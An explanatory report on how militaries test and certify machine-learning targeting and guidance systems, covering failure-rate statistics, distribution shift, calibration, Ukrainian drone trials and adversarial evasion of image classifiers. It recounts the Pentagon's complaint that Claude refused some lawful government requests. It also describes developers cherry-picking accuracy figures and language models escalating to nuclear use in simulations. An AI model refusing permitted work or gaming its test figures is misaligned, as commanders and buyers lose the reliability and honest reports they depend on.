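Two papers from 1993 examined testing when the limit is very low. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered life-critical software, such as the programs that fly airliners, where a common target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/p rule, showing that software meets this target takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years.

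Butler and Finelli also considered a popular way around the problem, in which separate teams write versions of a program and the versions vote. If the versions fail independently, engineers can multiply their small failure probabilities to get a much smaller one. But experiments had found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, and showing that the versions are independent enough would take an infeasible amount of testing.

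Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London came to a similar conclusion after looking at other evidence, such as the record of earlier products and the improvement of a program as engineers fix its faults. In a version of one of their results, an assessor starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n successes, the probability that the next m trials also succeed is then (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 299 successes, the chance that the next 300 trials all succeed is exactly one half, so a clean record only weakly supports predictions that extend far beyond it.

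Driverless cars face the same difficulty. Zhao and colleagues give one fatal accident in 10 billion miles as an example of a rate that such cars may aim for. Showing with 95% confidence that the cars meet this rate would take about 30 billion miles without a fatal accident. When they wrote, the cars of Waymo, a US developer, had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads.

Target classifiers can be useful without reaching rates like these, but the argument still applies to them because the more a force uses a system, the lower the error limit it needs. Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 trials without an error, each on a new, correctly labelled example. Running that many trials is conceivable, though hard, with photographs, but not with live firings.

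### Starting from a partial belief

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, from how its developers built it or how similar systems have performed. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the test results. The assessor states a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as the results come in. But few people can state a complete prior without making up parts of it, and those parts can determine the result when a test produces few or no failures.

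In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors need to state only beliefs that they can defend. An assessor might say that she is 80% confident that the failure rate is below some value. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever of them leads to the least favourable conclusion.

Suppose the assessor wants to be 95% sure that the failure rate is no more than 1 in 1,000, and before testing she is 80% confident that it is no more than 1 in 10,000. Her statement leaves open where within each range the probability lies. After a clean run, the worst arrangement puts the whole 80% at exactly 1 in 10,000, because among the good rates this one makes a clean run least likely. It puts the other 20% just above 1 in 1,000, where the system is unacceptable but still has the best chance of a clean run. After n trials without failure, the probability that the system meets the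 limit is then at least

0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ).

Her confidence reaches 95% after 1,731 trials. If she had started only 50% confident, she would need 3,270 trials, and at 10% she would need 5,710. The zero-failure rule, which does not depend on her earlier beliefs, requires 2,995.

A single failure increases the number of trials needed much more here than under the simple rule. Zhao and colleagues extended the method to cover failures, because systems that use machine learning sometimes fail in operation. Their version also requires an estimate of the lowest failure rate that current technology could achieve. If the assessor puts this at 1 in a million, the worst arrangement moves the 80% to that value. A system that good would almost never fail, so a failure is strong evidence that the system belongs to the bad 20%. The number of trials needed rises from 1,731 to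 8,472.

The initial 80% is the weak point when this method is used for a classifier. For conventional software, that figure might rest on a proof or on a strict development standard with a long record. But nobody can prove that a target classifier's labels are right, and earlier classifiers dealt with other targets in other places, so their record may justify very little confidence.

### Trials that repeat one another

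All these figures, except those from the worst-case treatment of prior beliefs, depend on the trials being independent. Frames from one video of the same lorry are not independent, because a classifier that mislabels the lorry in one frame will probably mislabel it in the next.

Salako and Zhao use a model with two numbers. The first, x, is the overall failure rate, and the second, λ, is the probability that a failure follows a failure. If λ equals x, the trials are independent. Otherwise, a failure follows a success with probability (1 − λ)x/(1 − x), and the probability of n successes in a row is

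(1 − x) · (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹.

The table gives the results for a classifier that fails 1 time in 100.

| Probability that a failure follows a failure | Chance of 299 successes in a row | Trials needed to reduce that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent trials) | 5% | 299 |
| 0.5 | 22% | 591 |
| 0.9 | 73% | 2,956 |
| 1 | 99% | No number is enough |

In the last row the first trial settles all the others, as if the testers had photographed one lorry 299 times.

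Assessors rarely know λ. Salako and Zhao let them state how much they doubt that the trials are independent, and again calculate the worst case. They conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. A simplified version of the earlier example also shows that more clean trials can lower an assessor's confidence. Suppose that 1 percentage point of the 20% she assigned to a bad system goes to one that fails 1 time in 1,000 with a λ of 1. After 3,000 clean trials she can be about 97% sure that the system meets the limit, but after 30,000 she can be only 80% sure. Even a system that failed only 1 time in 10,000 would almost certainly have failed by then, so such a long clean run suggests that the trials are not independent.

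### Assumptions that war strains

Test results apply only to the conditions tested. An error-free test on photographs of desert roads does not bound the error rate in a snow-covered town, and an enemy will try to make conditions in the field differ from those in the test.

Testers also need to know the right answer. On a test range they know it, because they parked the vehicles themselves. With pictures from a war, the labels are analysts' judgements, and perhaps nobody will ever learn who was in a building. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier will appear to fail 1 time in 100, while a classifier that has learned the analysts' mistakes will appear to do better.

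The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. Retraining changes the parameters, so 2,995 clean trials of the old version are evidence about a model that the force no longer uses. Those trials may still be useful, since the new version often resembles the old one. Zhao and colleagues offer a way to use them. The assessor states what she can justify about how the old and new failure rates are related, and the method assumes the worst case consistent with that. But a retrained classifier can fail on pictures that it used to classify correctly, so a claim that the new version is at least as good needs its own support.

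If developers used a test's failures to guide retraining, running the same test again is a poor substitute for new trials. It shows whether they fixed the faults they knew about, but the zero-failure rule applies only to pictures that played no part in building the model.

A model that keeps learning in the field is even harder to certify. In Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, Ayeza Areej of the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies in Islamabad points out that certification shows only that a system met certain requirements at one time and under specified conditions. An enemy can also use camouflage, deception or electronic warfare to corrupt the data the weapon learns from. Areej describes recent drone attacks in Ukraine that reportedly involved no human operator, but acknowledges that none involved a weapon adapting to battlefield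 data. A force can avoid the problem of a weapon changing after certification by fixing the parameters before use and testing every new version. If it updates a classifier each week and wants an error-rate limit of 1 in 1,000, it needs at least 2,995 fresh trials each week.

### Accuracy figures that developers select

A reported accuracy can mislead because of how the developer arrived at it. In *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing*, Janssens and Middeldorp (2026) take the term "probability hacking" from science, where researchers sometimes try one analysis after another until the numbers look good. Their paper, written at Delft University of Technology and the Dutch research organisation TNO, considers radar that uses a learned model to detect small drones.

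A system's accuracy figure may not apply to threats that were missing from its data. In one hypothetical case, a start-up wins a contract because its drone-detection system did best in tests in both urban and rural areas. The start-up does not intend to mislead the buyer, but it does not mention that all its data came from fixed-wing drones. The system works well until attackers use a drone with rotors, which it fails to detect.

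In the other case, a force demands at least 85% accuracy. The manufacturer trains its model only on data from clear, dry weather, and an employee manipulates the accuracy figure to meet the threshold. After the sale, the force asks to see the research design, and the company refuses, citing trade secrets. In a hailstorm, the radar triggers too early, the defenders fire at the wrong moment, and the attack destroys the base.

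A developer can get the same effect without falsifying anything. A model that is right 80% of the time has about a 13% chance of scoring 85 or more on a test of 100 pictures. If the developer tests it on ten separate sets of 100 and reports only the best score, the chance that the reported score is 85 or more rises to about 75%.

Janssens and Middeldorp propose that developers register their research design in advance, including later updates to the model. If a developer reported results from only one of ten test sets, a buyer could then ask about the other nine. This seems sensible, but it works only if someone checks the developer's work against the registration. The paper has no data on how often selective reporting happens in military procurement or on whether registration reduces it.

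They also object to defining responsible AI as meeting a high accuracy threshold, since a threshold gives developers a reason to adjust their figures. That is a fair warning when the seller runs the test, but there is much less risk of this when a force runs the test itself, using its own pictures and keeping them secret.

### Rules that require confidence without a number

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires rigorous verification and realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts, to provide "sufficient confidence" in how a weapon will behave. If the system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, testers must evaluate it again. The directive sets no confidence level or maximum error rate, so officials could accept 299 error-free trials or require more than 29,956.

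Some of this vagueness is deliberate. The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and Just Security recounts that US diplomats defended the lack of a fixed definition in 2016, arguing that the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. The same reasoning applies to error rates. A false alarm rate that is tolerable in a stretch of sea with no civilian ships could be disastrous in a town. This is a reason not to set one number for all weapons, but officials can still write down a number for each weapon and setting, with the trials that support it.

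Weapons that the directive covers need senior approval twice, once before formal development and once before fielding. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy must agree both times. The under secretary for research must also agree before development, and the under secretary for acquisition must agree before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, though Congress now requires notice of any waiver.

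Outsiders know little about how the senior review set up in 2012 works. Human Rights Watch cited a 2019 finding that no weapon was known to have gone through it. In January 2023 a Pentagon official told civil society groups at a briefing that he could not comment on individual systems. Congress has since required annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

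The directive also excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Software that only recommends targets, such as Maven, therefore appears to fall outside its review, although a false alarm from such software can lead to a strike on the wrong building.

The White House's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed in September 2026, and no revised text is publicly known. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum of 28 September in which Hegseth, the defence secretary, sped up approvals for systems that defend against drones. Under the memorandum, legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need. Officials must issue interim or conditional approvals where testing indicates low or manageable risk, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay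 alongside the risk of using the system.

The memorandum has a reasonable purpose, since troops without a working defence may die while they wait for paperwork. It also bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. For a learned system, the effect of this rule depends largely on whether officials count retraining as a material change. Retraining can alter any of the system's errors without changing its hardware or product name. In November, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Hegseth had issued a corrected version of counter-drone guidance, apparently the same memorandum.

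Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires states that have joined the treaty to determine whether using a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out its own review and does not have to publish it. The article does not specify a test method or a maximum error rate. The United States has not joined the treaty but reviews new weapons as a matter of policy. To judge whether a force can direct a learned weapon at lawful targets, a reviewer needs an estimate of the weapon's error rate in the expected conditions of use. An approval based on that estimate is less well supported after the weapon is retrained.

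The British Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its policy on dependable artificial intelligence, in November 2024. The policy applies to AI across defence, including decision-support software as well as weapons. It requires teams to assess risks and gather evidence of performance throughout a system's life, and it makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their organisations. Like the American directive, it sets no common numerical error limit and leaves the people responsible for each project to decide what performance is acceptable.

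When rules leave this much to judgement, it matters who carries out the tests. In 1983 the US Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to oversee weapons tests independently of the services that buy the weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cuts would save about $300 million a year. The services still run their own operational tests, but fewer independent specialists now check whether the trials were realistic and the reports complete.

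A further reorganisation gives influence over testing to people whose task is to get autonomous systems into use. A memorandum of 30 September 2026 created Project Agincourt, a plan for a new military command for autonomous warfare. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the office in charge will try out a way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, and the office may become the main influence on testing priorities for several years. The article also describes a single task force as the one to watch for developments in operational testing, training and deployment. Close contact between testers and users can make trials more realistic, but it also gives the people who want to deploy a system more say in whether it has passed.

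### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also set its own limit, as Anthropic tried to do with Claude. According to Anthropic's court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using the model in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, then insisted in September 2025 that it be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says in the petition that it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

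Anthropic argued that current frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, were not reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement, according to PJ Media's opinion piece *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). The company knows more than its customers about how its model fails, but it also has a reputation to protect and was asking for a say in how a government fights.

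The Pentagon wanted to decide for itself which lawful uses to make of a product it had bought. It also complained about reliability, because commanders could not be certain that a model with restrictions built in by its supplier would perform a lawful task when they needed it. PJ Media reports that, according to the court record, Claude refused some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Although the Pentagon denies that its AI selects targets by itself, its April targeting doctrine, as quoted by NDTV, warns that future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

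Testers could run trials to count how often the model picks a wrong target and how often it refuses a lawful request, and could set a limit for each kind of failure. Neither side gives such a figure in the public accounts of the case.

The legal dispute has been about procurement. On 4 March 2026 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Thubron notes in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that the label is more commonly associated with foreign adversaries and that Anthropic is reportedly the first American company to receive it. Military contractors had to certify that they were not using Anthropic's models in Pentagon work.

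The two laws led to two cases. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found the designation under one of the laws unlawful. That law defines a supply chain risk narrowly, as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert government systems. She also held that the Pentagon had violated the company's right to free speech.

The other law is broader. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under that law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant under this law. Judge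 Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress meant. The majority did not need to decide whether Claude was reliable enough to choose targets, and neither opinion, as reported, did so.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider its September ruling. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the September ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems.

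## Why performance in the field differs from performance in tests

In war, the images and signals a model receives keep changing and come to differ from those its developers used to train and test it. Engineers call this distribution shift. The error rate can multiply even though the model's parameters stay the same. In the few military cases with public figures, recognition accuracy fell by half or more.

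### What war changes

A classifier trained on desert footage may rely on the contrast between a dark vehicle and pale sand. Snow covers the hull and changes the brightness of everything around it, and summer leaves hide vehicles that were visible in March. A new sensor angle can matter just as much. A tank seen from the side has a turret and gun barrel in profile, but from directly above it looks like a rectangle with a line across it.

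Fighting also changes the objects themselves. Crews repaint their vehicles, hang branches on them and weld metal cages over the top to stop drones. An explosion can blow the turret off a tank, which is then no longer a threat but still looks much like a tank. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, point out that such changes build up as a war goes on. New uniforms or legal definitions can also change the correct label for an image that looks the same as before. Their white paper argues from general principles of machine learning and contains no measurements.

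Civilians behave differently under fire. They may drive at night without headlights, travel in convoys, carry bundles or shelter in buildings that soldiers have just left. If a model learned from earlier footage that groups moving at night are usually fighters, it will raise more false alarms once shelling begins, and many of the people it wrongly flags will be families trying to get away.

### Why a held-out test does not reveal the problem

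Developers usually shuffle their labelled images, train the model on one part and test it on the rest, known as the held-out set. This test can reveal that a model has merely memorised its training images. But shuffling gives both parts the same mixture of places, seasons and sensors, so the test cannot reveal a weakness that appears only when the mixture changes.

The overall error rate is a weighted average, calculated by multiplying the error rate in each condition by the share of images taken in that condition and adding the results. The figures below are invented.

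| Condition | Error rate | Share of test images | Share of images in a winter campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 5% | 98% | 20% |
| Snow | 60% | 2% | 80% |
| Overall error rate | | 6.1% | 49% |

The same model is wrong on 6.1% of the test images and 49% of the images in the field. A test ten times larger with the same mixture of images would only measure the 6.1% error rate more precisely. If the test collection contained no snow, the test error rate would be 5% whether the model failed on a tenth of snowy images or all of them.

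Shuffling video frames before dividing them into training and test sets makes the problem worse, because neighbouring frames of the same lorry can land in both sets, and the model is then tested on frames close to ones it has already seen. Developers can make the test harder and more realistic by holding back all the data from some places or seasons, though this still covers only differences that exist somewhere in the collected data.

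Even small differences between test data and new data can reduce accuracy. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across a broad range of models, although nobody had tried to make the new photographs harder or to deceive the models.

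### The 2021 Air Force test and Maven's record

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program, which Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program did well in perfect conditions, using data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at an angle. When testers switched to a sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", according to Simpson, while its stated confidence was 90%. He blamed the training data for the errors.

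The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test does not show which of them caused the low score. Simpson gave round figures and did not say how many images were used. Air Force Times later described the 25% as a score in "real conditions", but it came from a test, not from combat.

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, describes the early use of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began with drone video. The Maven team sent its first algorithms to Somalia in 2017, where special operators found them useless and disconnected them. With a contractor's help, the operators later got some value from them. During one raid, an algorithm picked out a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. Even so, more than half of the algorithms' detections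 were wrong.

The public heard a more favorable figure at the time. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated a claim of about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began. That figure is a general accuracy, while the other covers only the marks the software made, so the two may measure different things. Still, a reader who saw only the 80% claim would not have guessed the other figure.

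Manson told The Wire China that once the algorithms worked well enough in deserts, US forces tried them in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. Accuracy fell to 30% or lower. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of her book, puts the success rate in Afghanistan at 70%.

In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms failed to recognise objects in snow and could not distinguish intact tanks from tanks without turrets, so they were useless for assessing damage after a strike. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%.

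In the best-known comparison with people, from 2024, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, falling to 30% in snow, according to Bloomberg figures relayed by the Kyiv Independent. Without a figure for soldiers in snow, nobody can tell how much of that drop is due to the software. Air Force Times has since restated the numbers as accuracy on "objects" in bad weather or poor visibility, which is a broader claim than tanks in snow. Manson also reports that the Maven team struggled for lack of a human baseline. Its members argued that the comparison was unfair because software can search far more territory than people can and leave people to check what it finds.

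These results for image models are old, and the models have changed since. Manson's more recent account concerns ships. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and the team has since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that recognises a Chinese destroyer. She also learned that many problems remain and that accuracy is still below what anyone would want. On a boat with a single camera, a drop of ocean spray can interrupt the tracking.

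### Why a confident error is worse than an uncertain one

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives labels 90% confidence, about 90% of them are correct. Simpson's program was right 25% of the time at that confidence, a gap of 65 percentage points.

Calibration is separate from accuracy. Three hypothetical models each mark 100 vehicles as military, and 25 of each model's marks are correct. Analysts investigate every mark with a confidence of at least 80% and set the others aside.

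| Model | Stated confidence | Marks passed on | Wrong marks passed on | Real targets set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% for all 100 | 100 | 75 | 0 |
| B | 25% for all 100 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| C | 90% for 20, about 9% for 80 | 20 | 2 | 7 |

Models B and C are both well calibrated, though only C separates good marks from bad ones. Model B is nearly useless, but the commander can tell that from its confidence figures. Model A passes 75 civilian vehicles down the chain with a strong recommendation.

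A model's overconfidence can also outweigh better evidence. Suppose a model labels a vehicle military with 90% confidence, but an analyst notices something about it that is four times as likely if the vehicle is civilian. The model's stated confidence means odds of 9 to 1 that the vehicle is military. If the analyst's evidence is independent of the model's, it lowers those odds to 9 to 4, or a 69% chance. But if labels given 90% confidence are right only 25% of the time, the odds start at 1 to 3 and the analyst's evidence lowers them to 1 to 12, or a chance of about 8%.

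Neural networks can assign high confidence to their labels for unfamiliar images because they calculate confidence without comparing the image with the training images. A two-class network typically calculates a number z from the image and converts it to a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If an odd angle or an unusual sensor happens to double z from 2.2 to 4.4, the confidence rises from 90% to nearly 99%, although the network has less basis for its label.

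### Guided drones in Ukraine

Most of the recent field figures come from Ukraine and concern a narrower task called terminal guidance. A pilot selects a target on the video feed, and software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The Institute for the Study of War, a US research organisation, says such software stores an image of the target and locks on to it, even when the target moves. A hit therefore shows that the drone reached whatever the pilot chose, but not whether the software can tell a military lorry from a civilian one.

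The most quoted result is a rise in drone hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80% with guidance. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* attributes it to a report by CSIS, a Washington research institute, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military personnel and manufacturers. Interviews can support the view that guidance helps a great deal, but they are not a trial. Pilots may have chosen easier targets for the new drones, and manufacturers have a commercial interest in reporting high hit rates.

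One manufacturer, The Fourth Law, gives almost the same figures. Its founder told The Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20% to 80%, but called the results preliminary. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary of a Le Monde report, the first ten test launches with the company's module all hit. By the zero-failure rule, ten hits in a row are still compatible with a miss rate as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

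Some drone operators rate AI guidance lower than its developers do. In Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), an operator called Michael disputes developers' claims of 80% and argues that a skilled pilot with a good technical setup can do as well. The software he describes could lock on only if the target stood out clearly from its background, and current systems had trouble tracking soldiers in woodland. Another pilot told Euromaidan Press (2025) in September that the technology was "still raw" and performed badly against a vehicle on uneven ground. But a pilot told Reuters, in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), that one long-range strike would have been impossible without AI guidance. Comparing AI guidance with a perfect pilot can therefore mislead, because under heavy jamming the alternative is often a drone that hits nothing.

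The nearest thing to an independent measurement is a government trial announced in September 2026 and described in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Seven companies each had up to three attempts. In each attempt, the drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it without help from the pilot. Six companies achieved the two hits needed to pass.

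If a drone hits with probability p and its attempts are independent, it passes with probability 3p² − 2p³. A drone that hits half the time has an even chance of passing, and one that hits 80% of the time has a 90% chance. A pass is therefore weak evidence about any one company's drone. The combined results are stronger evidence, because if all seven drones hit only half the time, the chance of six or more passes would be about 6%. The drones performed reasonably well against one kind of vehicle, and the published description of the scenario doesn't mention camouflage or jamming.

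The ministry also announced that the number of successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. Troops could have produced the same increase by launching ten times as many drones, with no change in the hit rate.

The HX-2, an attack drone made by the German company Helsing, is a rare case of a product with hit figures from both a test range and the front. UNITED24 Media relays reports that it hit with all 17 launches in a trial at Munster in Germany in October 2025. Militarnyi's *WELT*, a summary of an article in the German newspaper Die Welt, cites a Ukrainian document that records 5 hits in 14 cases at the front. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Seventeen hits in 17 launches are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true hit rate as low as 84%, and a drone with that rate would score 5 or fewer hits in fewer than one in 10,000 series of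 14 launches.

Sources disagree about the cause. According to Militarnyi, the document cites unstable video, limited ability to acquire targets and awkward touch controls. Defence24 blames Russian jamming. According to European Pravda's *Media* (2026), Bloomberg's sources described trouble at take-off and said that some AI components for autonomous control were missing. Helsing (2026) disputes Bloomberg's account and says that the unit that tested the drone then asked for more than 1,000. The two figures illustrate how much a result on a test range can differ from performance at the front, but they don't measure image recognition.

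Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. His company works on the technology, so he has no obvious reason to understate its performance. A capture rate this low is compatible with a high hit rate among the targets that are captured. If software finds 45% of targets and guidance hits 80% of those, the drones hit 36% of all targets. According to The Decoder's summary of CSIS, software recognises targets at up to 2 kilometres in optimal conditions but at an average of 1 kilometre in combat.

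A drone relies more on target recognition when it must find a target on its own, far from its operator. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned in 2026 that an error during a 200-kilometre autonomous flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

### An opponent looks for the errors

An enemy studies a classifier and can deliberately change the share of each condition in the weighted average above, which would otherwise depend on natural factors such as weather. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of vehicles on average but 60% of those under one type of netting. If the enemy discovers this and puts the netting on every vehicle, the miss rate becomes 60%. The relevant error rate is then the one in the worst condition that the enemy can find and has the means to create.

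If a hundred drones use the same model parameters and one misidentifies an object, the rest will probably misidentify it too in the same conditions. Sending more drones therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent.

Public experiments show that attacks can have large effects, though mostly on older models. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt et al., 2018) reports that stickers on a stop sign caused a network to misread it in every laboratory image and in about 85% of video frames from a moving car, although a person would still have recognised the sign. Proofs of local robustness would not have covered the stickers, which change some pixels far more than those proofs allow.

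Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras*, added a small printed pattern to photographs of people. A common detector then found only about 26% of the people it had found in the unaltered photographs. With a patch of random noise instead, it found 87%, so the particular pattern caused most of the drop, not the covering of part of the body. Such patterns can lose much of their effect at other distances and angles, or against a model the designer has not studied.

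Simple tricks can also defeat these systems. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, recounts in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) how engineers trained a system to detect approaching people by having US Marines walk around it for several days. Eight Marines then tried to reach it unseen. Some somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree, and the system detected none of them. Eight people in one exercise are a small sample, but they all evaded detection without knowing the system's parameters.

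Deception can also produce false alarms. An attacker can waste a missile on a decoy tank. An enemy who learns what makes a classifier label a vehicle as military could make a civilian vehicle look that way, exposing its driver to attack. Software may counter some of these tricks. The Decoder, citing CSIS, reports that developers design Ukrainian models to spot decoys and camouflage that fool human eyes. Matviyuk's estimate suggests that camouflage still often works.

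### Language models fail differently

A language model can invent a fact, as in the false report about a Chinese ship's cargo, or give different advice when someone rewords the question. It can also give different answers to an identical question, because it assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text and software usually picks among them at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always picks the most probable piece.

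Inconsistency matters to a commander even if each answer sounds reasonable. If a model recommends a strike in 70% of runs on one case, two officers who submit that case separately will get opposite recommendations 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Taking the majority answer from many runs makes the result more stable, but it can still be consistently wrong.

In DASH-2, a US Air Force exercise reported in 2025, AI tools and human staff each had to plan strikes on a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. Breaking Defense reported that the staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, but not all of the AI plans would have worked. The AI tools were faster, but judging which side was more reliable would require knowing what share of each side's plans were workable.

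*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) reports simulations of crisis decisions by five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, copies of one model played eight nations for 14 turns. The researchers ran ten simulations per model in each of three scenarios. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict.

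In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) gave five models the same simulated crisis repeatedly, let them answer in free text and scored how far the answers differed in meaning. All five gave materially different advice from one run to the next, and some recommended courses of action with almost nothing in common. Setting the temperature to zero did not eliminate the inconsistency. For most of the models, rewording the question without changing its meaning could alter the answer more than random sampling did.

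The advice also depends on the choice of model. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (Jensen et al., 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios written by experts. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama model recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. The models also tended to recommend less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. A force that changes suppliers, as the Pentagon has been doing, may therefore get different advice on the same case even if its own policy has not changed.

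Developers have replaced all of those models, but the most recent of these studies used newer ones. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when there was a deadline. A leader might reasonably act differently under a deadline, so this is not inconsistency in the strict sense. Still, a trial without time pressure would have been a poor guide to how the model behaved under it, and 21 games among imaginary states are weak evidence of what a model would advise in a real war.

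### What the remedies have achieved

Wider training data is the remedy with the best field evidence. After Maven's failures in Ukraine, the team collected satellite images of Russian tanks and had its suppliers retrain the algorithms. Manson reports that detection scores that had fallen to between 10% and 30% began to recover, but that this took time. That delay matters because a force may rely on the software most in the first days of a war. Labelling is also expensive. One US agency that runs part of Maven has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

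In *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, Hale (2026) describes a plan by the US company Enabled Intelligence to train models on 500,000 hours of video from the war. No results have been published yet. The footage should help models identify Russian vehicles in Ukrainian weather, but it may do little to help them identify ships near Taiwan. Developers can also generate artificial images of rare equipment, but these contain only the variations that someone thought to include or that the generator has learned.

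Correcting a model's confidence estimates takes little computation and works well on familiar data. Guo and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, divided a network's raw scores by a single number chosen on held-out images. For one network, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from about 16.5 percentage points to 1.3. But when Ovadia and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, distorted test images by increasing amounts, calibration deteriorated, including in networks corrected this way. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks gave the best calibration under distortion, though it also got worse as the distortion grew.

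Another approach is to detect unfamiliar inputs before trusting the label. The software scores each image on how unlike the training data it seems, and sends the highest-scoring images to a person. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares many such methods. A simple one, which treats low confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity, rated an image of an unknown kind as less familiar than an image of a known kind about 85% of the time when the two kinds were very different, and about 76% of the time when they were similar. Guessing would give 50%. The difficult military cases are the similar ones, such as a farm vehicle that resembles a missile launcher.

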